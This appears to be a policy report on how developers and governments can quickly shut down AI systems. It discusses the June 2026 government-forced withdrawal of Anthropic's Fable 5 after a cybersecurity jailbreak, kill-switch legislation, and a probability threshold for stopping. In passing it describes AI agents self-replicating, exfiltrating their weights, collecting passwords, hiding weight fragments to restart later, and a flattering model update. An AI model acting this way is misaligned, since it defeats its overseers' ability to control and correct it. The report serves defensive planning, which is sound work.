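The company's own authority is the fastest to use, and it covers all eight steps of a graduated response. The company can still easily lose hours if the person who sees the alert isn't allowed to act on it. Authority could reasonably depend on how much is being shut down. Software can pause a session and an on-call engineer can end a research run, while withdrawing a model from every customer might need a named executive, or a deputy when the executive is unreachable. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives part of this authority to on-call teams, who are expected to pause the activity themselves.

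*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) recommends that developers define clear escalation protocols and train on them regularly. It also recommends that governments protect whistleblowers, since an employee who thinks a shutdown is overdue may have no power to order one.

But a company's authority to order a shutdown works only if the company agrees there is a danger. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models even though Anthropic did not agree there was a danger.

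### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

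On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, that its researchers had used to get cybersecurity help Fable was supposed to refuse. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon's motives puzzled many observers because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

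Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Nolan's source said the government had not mentioned such a threat before.

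The models were still available at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

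The withdrawal came roughly a day after Amazon's first call and about four hours and 40 minutes after the letter, less time than OpenAI needed in July to begin stopping its own test runs.

### A serious flaw or ordinary security work

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defended the order. He said a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a jailbreak that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Other officials called the export controls a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

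Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. It was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws. In Anthropic's later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to demonstrate how one flaw could be exploited, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

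Anthropic has the stronger technical argument so far. If weaker models can do the same work, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. But much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, most of which it ran after the order. On Friday afternoon, officials had a credible company's report of a gap in the safeguards of a model that was exceptionally capable at hacking. Anthropic considers it likely that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials may not have been able to tell within a few hours that the reported jailbreak was much narrower.

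Even so, a partial shutdown might have been enough. Anthropic could have sent all of Fable's security-related requests to a weaker model over the weekend while both sides examined the report. That would have inconvenienced some programmers, but everyone else could have kept using Fable.

### How access returned

Talks began almost at once. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to the department's letter, quoted in Fortune (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these partners included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day.

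In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined both the new safeguards and the old ones that had led to the order, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

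Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. Such a scale could have given the two sides specific criteria to debate on 12 June. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored low on the first criterion.

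Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) that it was unclear what changes had satisfied the Commerce Department, particularly on access by foreign nationals. The order had been about that access, yet users around the world got Fable back at the same time as Americans.

### A quick stop under a borrowed law

The US government used export-control law to address a concern about a model's capabilities. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

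Anthropic withdrew Fable from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. If it could have, Americans would have kept access to the model and its jailbreak, while some of the researchers best placed to fix the problem would have lost access because they were foreign. A similar letter to OpenAI in July would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because the danger came from agents in OpenAI's own tests, not from foreign customers.

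Rozenshtein considers the legal authority plausible but doubts that using a model remotely counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The department cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries but applied the order to all foreign nationals. The essay also points out that a user who sends a prompt receives an answer, not the model's weights. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

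Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. Lawmakers from both parties questioned the bureau's approach, and one Democrat complained that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies.

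The order also caused problems abroad. Nolan quotes a British member of parliament who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable when it disappeared. French politicians warned against depending on technology that another country could shut off. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government about their models. That could hurt the response to a fast harm, because officials often learn of such a harm only when the developer tells them. In this case, though, Anthropic promised to share more, and one person told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House.

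The case shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours if its developer complies, even without a suitable law. But the letter settled little more than the scope, which is one of the seven decisions a tripwire requires. Officials had no published threshold that they could later show Fable had crossed, and Anthropic had no stated condition to meet before restarting, so the two sides had to negotiate one. The stop was fast partly because these questions were left open, and users then had to wait 18 days while they were settled.

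Both sides say they want a better process. Days earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Kessler expects more rules on releases, but told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### Laws that require a report

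Most existing laws on AI emergencies require the developer to report an incident but don't specify who may act on it. California's SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, according to CIO Dive. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives a new state office the power to write rules.

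The EU's code of practice sets a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The code counts self-exfiltration among these breaches. It is voluntary, but if developers of the most capable models don't sign it, they have to show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act.

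All these deadlines are long compared with the duration of the harms in the earlier sections. Palisade's chain of copies took less than three hours, and Hugging Face had cut off OpenAI's agents within two days of their first command. A company that used all of New York's 72 hours would have reported the attack after it was over. The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so they don't limit how long discovery takes.

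The reporting deadlines are better suited to slower harms. If a replicating system doubled every three days, as Zhou and Freeman expect on cheap devices, one infected device would become 32 by California's 15-day deadline. A report could still be useful then.

Neither state law gives an official the power to order a shutdown directly. California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the new bill did not require this, and developers only had to disclose whether they kept the ability.

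### Laws that could order a stop

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the act sets no timetable for an emergency, and the Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer first. The process is likely to take weeks rather than hours. The power also applies only to the European market, so a model withdrawn there could keep running in an American data centre.

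In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives. The bill is closer to what a fast-moving harm requires. It would oblige large developers to maintain the ability to suspend accounts, cut off users and shut a model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" has occurred.

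The bill doesn't specify how many hours a company has to carry out the order, but defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to court. A request for reconsideration would not suspend the order, and no answer from the secretary within five days would count as a refusal. This is sensible for a fast harm, because the model stays off while people argue. But a mistaken order could shut down a product for at least a week.

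Usefully, a covered incident doesn't have to cause damage, unlike a loss of weights under SB 53. A model only has to gain unauthorized access to its own weights or interfere with a lawful shutdown.

The sponsors say in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the Fable case, in which Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law". The text fits neither case well. It excludes anything in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test. The government could answer that the agents had left the controlled environment, but it would have to win that argument during an emergency. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the drafters probably didn't have this problem in mind when they wrote the exclusion.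 In the Fable case, the secretary would have no grounds for an order if the jailbreak had not yet led to a covered incident.

The larger weakness is that the secretary might have the power to act immediately but not know there was a reason to use it, because developers would have 15 days to report a covered incident. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), on the website of Ted Lieu's office, describes a separate bill from Moran that would shorten the reporting deadline to seven days. For the most serious incidents, the Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to tell Congress.

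| Measure | Status | What it provides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Used in June 2026, legal basis disputed | A ban on access by foreign nationals | Immediate effect, users cut off in under 5 hours |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | A report | 24 hours for imminent danger, otherwise 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | A report | 72 hours |
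| EU code of practice | Voluntary | A report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches |
| EU AI Act | In force | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No emergency timetable |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | A shutdown order | No fixed limit, and an appeal doesn't delay it |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Proposed | A report | 7 days |

Only the export-control letter has removed a leading model within hours. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably allow a removal that fast, on a firmer legal basis.

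Neither bill had become law by late November. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports that in September the Senate blocked another shutdown bill, from Republican senator John Kennedy. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, but President Trump had threatened to veto their legislation if they did. AI is one of the few subjects on which the parties might still cooperate.

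Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks legislators should require monitoring instead of a shutdown mechanism. He argues that AI systems can't yet seize computers on their own and resist being turned off. The attack on Hugging Face showed that they can now seize computers, but OpenAI could still turn off the systems involved. It lacked a warning that made it act. Gates is therefore right about the value of monitoring, but monitoring hardly replaces the authority to act on an alert, and that authority is most useful while systems can still be shut down.

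Federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary cooperation. S&P Global reports that a June executive order told agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Kessler added that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models whose developers didn't follow this path. Anthropic has also promised to work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing. None of these measures establishes a clear power to stop a running system, but a shared standard could require each company to name who may order a shutdown at any hour. An auditor could check this by calling that person at night and asking for a drill.

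### When officials don't know who is attacking

Legal authority may not help if officials can't agree on how to use it. RAND ran "Robot Insurgency", a crisis exercise about a global cyberattack, four times. RAND reports that participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else.

Shutting down an American company's model may end an attack if the model is acting on its own, but if another state is behind the attack, the shutdown could deprive defenders of a tool they need. Officials who wait until they are certain lose hours, and those who guess may make things worse. They can avoid this choice by starting with measures that help regardless of who the attacker is, such as isolating affected machines and blocking stolen logins, while analysts look for the source.

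Many participants thought that once the agents spread as widely as they did in the scenario, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier infrastructure and a detailed response plan before the crisis. The exercise shows how informed people reason under pressure, but four runs of one scenario aren't enough to establish how a real government would behave.

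Somani and colleagues had found the same lack of preparation three months earlier. Governments had no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear threshold for when to trigger an emergency response. They also relied heavily on developers for early warnings, with little independent checking. The report recommends a shared definition of loss of control with criteria for detecting it, mandatory reporting, tracking of computing resources and closer coordination between countries. Lieu's bill now offers one definition, but the bill has stalled, so no one can yet rely on it to decide when to act.

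### China's four phases

China handles all kinds of emergencies under a single law. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the law divides emergency management into four phases: preparing for and preventing emergencies, watching for early signs, containing the harm, and rebuilding. In February 2025 the government added AI security to its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from a national standards committee, updated that September, apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

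Zhang and colleagues propose possible measures for each phase for the most dangerous models. In the first phase, developers would tie safeguards to capability thresholds, similar to companies' if-then commitments, and set up channels to the authorities. In the second, authorities and computing providers would monitor for signs of rogue replication. The third would include suspending public and internal access to a critically dangerous model. The fourth would include blame-free investigations and exercises based on past incidents.

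Covering internal access matters because the July attack came partly from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. The framework also usefully assigns responsibilities before an emergency, through institutions that already handle floods and epidemics. But these are largely proposals. Zhang and colleagues note that current Chinese rules mostly concern content and security, not catastrophic risks, and focus more on prevention than on emergency response in their own work.

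China's regulators can act quickly where the state controls the user. When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security concerns. That power wouldn't reach a copy on a private computer or a rented server abroad.

### Agreements drafted in advance

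No government can order a shutdown everywhere. Palisade's chain of copies ran in four countries, and the global measures Vermeer examined for use by a single state were all drastic or speculative. The London policy institute Chatham House therefore recommends that governments have draft agreements ready before a crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had led work on a full draft years before other countries were willing to accept it, so negotiators could move relatively quickly once there was political support.

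Chatham House proposes that states settle an agreement's scope, main obligations and wording before a crisis. The rest would be modular, so governments could choose the parts that fit the crisis. Existing bodies would enforce the agreement. Governments could leave the hardest questions, such as who bears the costs and how far sovereignty extends, until they decide whether to bring the agreement into force.

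If a cloud company in Finland is hosting an escaped copy of an American model, someone has to decide within hours whether a US request is enough to switch off a customer's server. Treaties can be slow to take effect. The Kigali Amendment, for example, took more than two years to enter into force after countries adopted it. A draft treaty could speed up the rules that follow a crisis, but it can't stop a system that spreads overnight unless states have already agreed whether such a request is enough.

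Other proposals from Chatham House are better suited to fast harms. The institute recommends that each country create emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions. Authorities could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. The order against Anthropic had no defined conditions and little transparency. Chatham House also suggests that allied countries share technical response teams, probably through the existing network of government AI safety institutes. If each safety institute had someone on call who could get a suspicious server switched off, responders could cover several countries in one night. But most of these institutes do research and testing, and their governments would first have to give them that authority.

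## How to recognize in advance when to skip steps

An engineer or official with the authority to stop a system has to decide whether to stop it at once or try something milder first. That is hard to judge well during an emergency, but much of the answer doesn't depend on the emergency's details. A developer knows beforehand how long its restrictions take to apply, what its systems can reach and who relies on them, so it can work out whether a milder step would be worth trying for each harm it can foresee. Responders then have little left to judge except whether the alarm is real.

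### Five questions to settle beforehand

1. Does the harm grow faster than one step takes? The developer compares the time it needs to apply a restriction and see the result with the time the harm needs to pass the containment limit. Times measured in drills are safer to use than times from a written plan.
2. Is there a point of no return? A complete copy of the weights on someone else's machine is one. European law already treats some irreversible harms as more urgent. As Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, explain, the AI Act gives companies ten days to report a death but only two to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The shorter deadline makes sense if officials can still limit the damage.
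3. Would a mild step warn an adversary or leave it able to adapt? A thief who runs into a new rate limit learns that somebody has noticed. A full stop gives the same warning but leaves less to work with. It may still leave something, and Gruetzemacher describes a system that hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a program that restarts it once the news suggests that governments have relaxed their measures. A faulty update, by contrast, doesn't react to anything.
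4. Does the operator lose its means of control as the harm proceeds? Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, build time into their definition: staff have lost control of a company's internal agents when they can no longer reliably halt or reverse the agents' changes soon enough to prevent serious harm. An agent that collects passwords, as OpenAI's agents did in July, shortens the time they have.
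5. Can the developer reverse the full stop cheaply? A research run can usually restart with the loss of some computing time. A public service may have customers who can't manage without it for an hour.

One answer can be decisive, so counting the answers would be a mistake. If a thief is about to steal the weights, it hardly matters that the thief is clumsy and the monitoring intact. None of the answers matters if the stop can't affect the harm, as with an open-weight model already running on other people's machines.

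Someone also has to be responsible for the answers. Carlucci and colleagues analysed the published safety frameworks of AI developers and found a named role that could expand a model's internal use before an audit was complete, but none that could reduce it. Companies may have assigned that authority privately.

### The decision rule

Let p be the chance that the alarm is true. If it is true, trying a milder step first leads to an extra loss, L, compared with stopping at once. If it is false, the stop costs C more than the milder step would have. Going straight to the stop is better on average if

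p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C/(C + L).

Suppose a false stop costs $20 million more than a milder step, and trying the milder step against a real attack adds $2 billion to the damage. Stopping is then the better choice if the chance that the alarm is true is above 20/2,020, or about 1%. If that chance is 2%, trying the milder step costs $40 million on average and stopping costs $19.6 million. The developer should stop, even though 49 out of 50 such stops will be mistaken.

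C and L are both differences, and people can easily include too much in them. If a real attack would eventually force a shutdown anyway, the cost of that shutdown cancels out. If the milder step might end the harm by itself, L is smaller, because the developer might avoid the shutdown. L can even be zero or negative, and then skipping the step isn't justified even if the alarm is certain to be real.

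Doctors reason about treatment in much the same way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* contrasts malaria with lung cancer. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very likely, but they want to be nearly certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

In the earlier example of a service with a million sessions a day, only 0.03% of a single monitor's alarms were true. That is far below the 1% needed to justify a $20 million stop under the rule. With the same L, one alarm would still justify any stop that costs less than about $600,000, such as pausing the session.

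Even an accurate monitor may not be worth acting on if the loss it prevents is small. *RESCUE* (2026) reports tests of robots controlled by AI models, in which an alarm would stop the robot and restart its task. One monitor caught 88% of failures. Restarting would have been worthwhile only if the monitor had raised false alarms in at most about 1% of successful runs, but it did so in 7.25%. Only a failed task was at stake, so the harm from false stops outweighed the benefit of preventing failures.

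### When waiting is still right

It is right to wait for more information if it will arrive before the loss occurs. If a transfer of weights will take 28 hours and someone can look up the backup records in ten minutes, checking first uses little of the available time. If the transfer takes 17 minutes, the software should block it before staff investigate. If the stop is easy to reverse, staff can investigate with the system off.

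Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two thresholds for the probability of disease that determine when a doctor should test before treating. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test first only in between. The width of that middle range depends on the accuracy of the test, as *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains.

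For an AI system, the decision to skip steps also depends on time. Suppose C and L are still $20 million and $2 billion, and staff can run a check that misses 20% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 10% of false alarms. If the check misses a real attack, the developer tries the milder step and suffers the full extra loss.

| The result of the check arrives | Try the milder step if p is below | Stop at once if p is above |
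|---|---|---|
| Before any of the loss | 0.12% | 4.3% |
| After half of the loss | 0.25% | 1.5% |
| After all of the loss | 1% | 1% |

The developer should check first if the chance that the alarm is true falls between the two figures. At 3%, it should wait for the result if the harm is slow, but stop at once if half of the damage would be done before the result arrives. The check is useless in the last row, so only the simple rule applies.

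Some questions take too much testing to settle during an emergency. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to the release of new models. In its example, a regulator thinks an unsafe release would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds that the model is unsafe. Before approving the release, the regulator needs at least 915 tests without a failure if the harm would appear once in 100 tries, and at least 92,097 if it would appear once in 10,000. A team facing a three-hour break-in can't count on running that many, so it shouldn't leave a system running in the hope of ruling out a rare fault.

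### Uncertain losses and people who depend on the system

L is usually the hardest number to estimate. It should be the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, which can be far from the most likely outcome. Suppose there is a 90% chance that delay adds $10 million to the damage and a 10% chance that it adds $2 billion. The average is $209 million, which puts the threshold at about 9%. A team that used the most likely figure would set the threshold at 67% and usually wait too long.

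Rough estimates are often good enough, though. With C at $20 million, the threshold is 9% if L is $200 million and 0.1% if L is $20 billion. A team that puts the chance of a real attack at 30% should stop in both cases, and can refine its estimate of L later.

The weakness of the rule is that anyone who wants a stop can justify it by imagining a large enough loss. If L is $2 trillion, the threshold is 0.001%, and almost any alarm exceeds it. Agreeing on L before the emergency, with the people who would lose money from a false stop, helps prevent this. L covers only the loss that stopping now would prevent. A chatbot that gives a strange answer might belong to a line of models that one day causes a catastrophe, but switching it off tonight instead of tomorrow would hardly reduce that risk.

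C can also be large, and it is probably growing. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky write in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that AI is becoming essential to running the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect it to replace workers gradually, which would leave fewer people able to step in when it fails. If a false stop costs $500 million instead of $20 million, the threshold rises from 1% to 20%. A developer that still uses the C it estimated at a model's launch may therefore stop the model too readily a year later.

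The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes much slower adoption. It found that in many settings where mistakes are dangerous, organizations still use simple statistical models that are decades behind the research. One reason is experience with tools like Epic's sepsis prediction system, which missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Both accounts may be right about different customers, so a developer has to ask its own customers how quickly they are adopting AI.

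Some of the harm from a false stop, such as harm to hospital patients, isn't financial, and no conversion of lives into dollars will satisfy everyone. The developer can avoid part of this problem by reducing C, for example by keeping an older model ready as a substitute or requiring customers in critical sectors to practise working without the system. A clear path to restarting, which the US government's order of June 2026 lacked, would also reduce C.

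### Three published classifications

Several researchers have sorted loss-of-control incidents by type or severity, which should help responders choose a response. Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 goes furthest towards matching incidents to responses. It classifies AI systems that are working against human control by how capable they are and how deeply they have embedded themselves in infrastructure. A weak system without a foothold is a nuisance, while a capable one without a foothold is in the self-exfiltration window. Many modest agents copying themselves across clouds and consumer devices form a swarm. The worst case is a capable, deeply embedded system.

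Gruetzemacher classifies accidents by the speed of events and how tightly the systems are linked, instead of by capability. Speed therefore counts only in classifying accidents, even though the self-exfiltration window is short by definition.

Gruetzemacher also suggests using a class of measures once the damage from the incident exceeds roughly what the measures would cause. This is sensible for something like cutting off electricity, which responders might otherwise never do. Even against a real threat, they should do it only if it prevents more harm than it causes. But responders have to count the damage they expect. If they count only the damage already done, they will act too late against a theft of weights, which may do no damage on the first day.

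Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Loss of Control Playbook* how Apollo Research arrived at its three bands: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios and kept the 12 concrete enough to estimate economic damage. They rated each by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it would be to keep the system from doing more harm and to interrupt what it had already set in motion. Eight scenarios fell into bounded loss of control, and four, all about human extinction, fell into strict loss of control.

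Persistence is close to what a responder needs to know, but Stix and colleagues used the same damage estimate for both ratings. All 12 scenarios therefore fall on one line, and the chart can't distinguish an expensive harm that ends when someone switches the system off from one that continues. The boundary between the lower two bands, about $1.4 billion in damage, comes from a US government threshold for national-level events. It prevents false alarms about an agent that deletes a customer's database, but it would also put newly stolen weights in the lowest band. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can move from one band to the next and that it may be hard to identify when control is lost.

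In a February 2026 report, the Institute for Security and Technology lists seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual drift in behaviour. It combines them into risk levels from 0 to 5. Signs that appear only in research put the risk at level 1, isolated incidents in real use at level 2, and widespread incidents at level 4. At level 5, control mechanisms have failed and corrections no longer work.

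The levels depend largely on how often something happens, so they suit the slow harms that the institute considers most likely better than a harm that is complete after one event. The scale allows for such harms to some extent, since two signs in the same system are enough for level 3 and three for level 4. A model that copied its weights out would show at least two signs, and a third if it lied about it. But responders would assign that rating after the copy had left. The institute warns that systems may already be in wide use by level 4, and that the time between detection and intervention may be too short at the most serious levels.

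None of the three classifications includes the time a responder needs, so none can determine by itself when to skip steps. They are more useful for estimating the rule's inputs. The institute's signs are evidence about p, particularly when several appear together. Persistence would help estimate L if someone measured it separately from cost. Gruetzemacher's classes give a rough idea of C for governments.

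### Six cases

| Case | Faster than one step? | Point of no return? | Able to adapt to a mild step? | Operator loses control? | Full stop cheap to reverse? | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected weight theft | Often | Yes, once the file is complete | Yes | Yes, over the copy | Yes, if it blocks only the transfer | Block the transfer at once |
| Replicating agent | Depends on doubling time | Yes, past the containment limit | Yes | Yes, copy by copy | Yes in research, less so in public use | Stop the agent and everything it runs |
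| Worm run through the developer's service | Often | Partly, since stolen data stay stolen | Yes, with new accounts | Not at first | Yes for an account, no for the model | Block the accounts and keys behind it |
| Jailbreak spreading among users | Sometimes | Only if it unlocks catastrophic help | Yes, by rewording | No | No | Restrict the affected topic |
| Sycophantic update | Rarely | For a few vulnerable users | No | No | Yes, with the old version ready | Return to the old version |
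| Slow growth in fraud | No | No, for most future losses | Yes, but so can banks | No | No | Escalate step by step |

The theft and the fraud have very different thresholds. If blocking a transfer by mistake costs $1 million because a backup finishes late, and a completed theft would cost $2 billion, the threshold is 0.05%. If withdrawing a model from everyone costs $100 million, and trying milder measures for a week allows only $1 million more in fraud losses, the threshold is 99%. These figures are invented, but the thresholds are so far apart that more accurate figures would probably not reverse the answer.

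It is less clear when to skip steps for a replicating agent, because the number of copies may double in an hour or in several days, and the developer often won't know which at first. The developer can reasonably assume the faster rate when the agent is running in a test, where stopping it unnecessarily does little harm. If copies are running on rented servers elsewhere, the developer should first call the companies that own the machines.

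In the worm case, the best first step depends almost entirely on whether the developer can identify the attackers' accounts. If the attackers are hidden among thousands of ordinary customers, the developer can stop them completely only by withdrawing the model. C then rises sharply, so restricting certain kinds of request may be the better start.

When a jailbreak appears, the developer has to judge what it unlocks. If weaker models already give the same help, as Anthropic found with the jailbreak reported in June, L is close to zero and a full withdrawal achieves little. If the jailbreak gives many people detailed help with a biological weapon, L is enormous and the developer should withdraw the model unless it can block the topic reliably within minutes.

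A full stop doesn't require an emergency. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT's model that flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later. The harm wasn't developing faster than the company could respond. But because the earlier version was available, fully withdrawing the new one had few drawbacks, and trying milder restrictions first would have had no advantage.

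### The argument for resilience

Some critics think the focus on fast shutdowns is misplaced. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will change more slowly, which will limit the pace of AI's effects. They call resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence against AI risks.

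Kapoor and Narayanan develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their main example is the early internet worms, which society dealt with by improving defences rather than having governments restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and improved browsers, operating systems and patching. These defences worked wherever an attack came from. By contrast, restricting AI models relies on a single barrier, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If that barrier is the main defence, the damage will be greater when it fails.

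They also worry about government overreach. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it responds to harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, and bypasses normal government through emergency declarations or executive orders. Governments have overreached this way before. The US once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some, although encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping.

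This is a strong case against making shutdown the usual answer to AI risk, and the criteria are mostly consistent with it. Only two of the six cases call for stopping the system itself immediately, and one of those is a routine return to an older version. The argument from slow adoption is weaker for attacks because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt anything. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes much further. Its forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to make any argument based on its current limits obsolete. A developer can block a 17-minute transfer without resolving this disagreement about how fast AI will advance.

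The worry about power applies mainly to governments. A company that halts its own agent for copying files to an unknown server is acting on evidence and restricting its own system, without using emergency power. The June order had all three features that Kapoor and Narayanan describe. They ask supporters of strong intervention to state where they would draw the line, and written criteria are one way to do that. A government that has published its conditions for an emergency stop will find it harder to order one for other reasons, especially if each order expires unless a court extends it.

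The history of worms supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view of resilience more in the long run than in the short run. They concede that attackers had the advantage for a while, that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help for a time. Hospitals, schools and power grids are still poorly defended, and better defences may take years to pay for and install. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a reason to expect that too little of this work will get done: everyone shares the benefits, while a few organizations bear the costs. Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent forums for coordination, which would also help with fast shutdowns. Resilience also can't reverse some losses, such as the theft of a developer's model weights.

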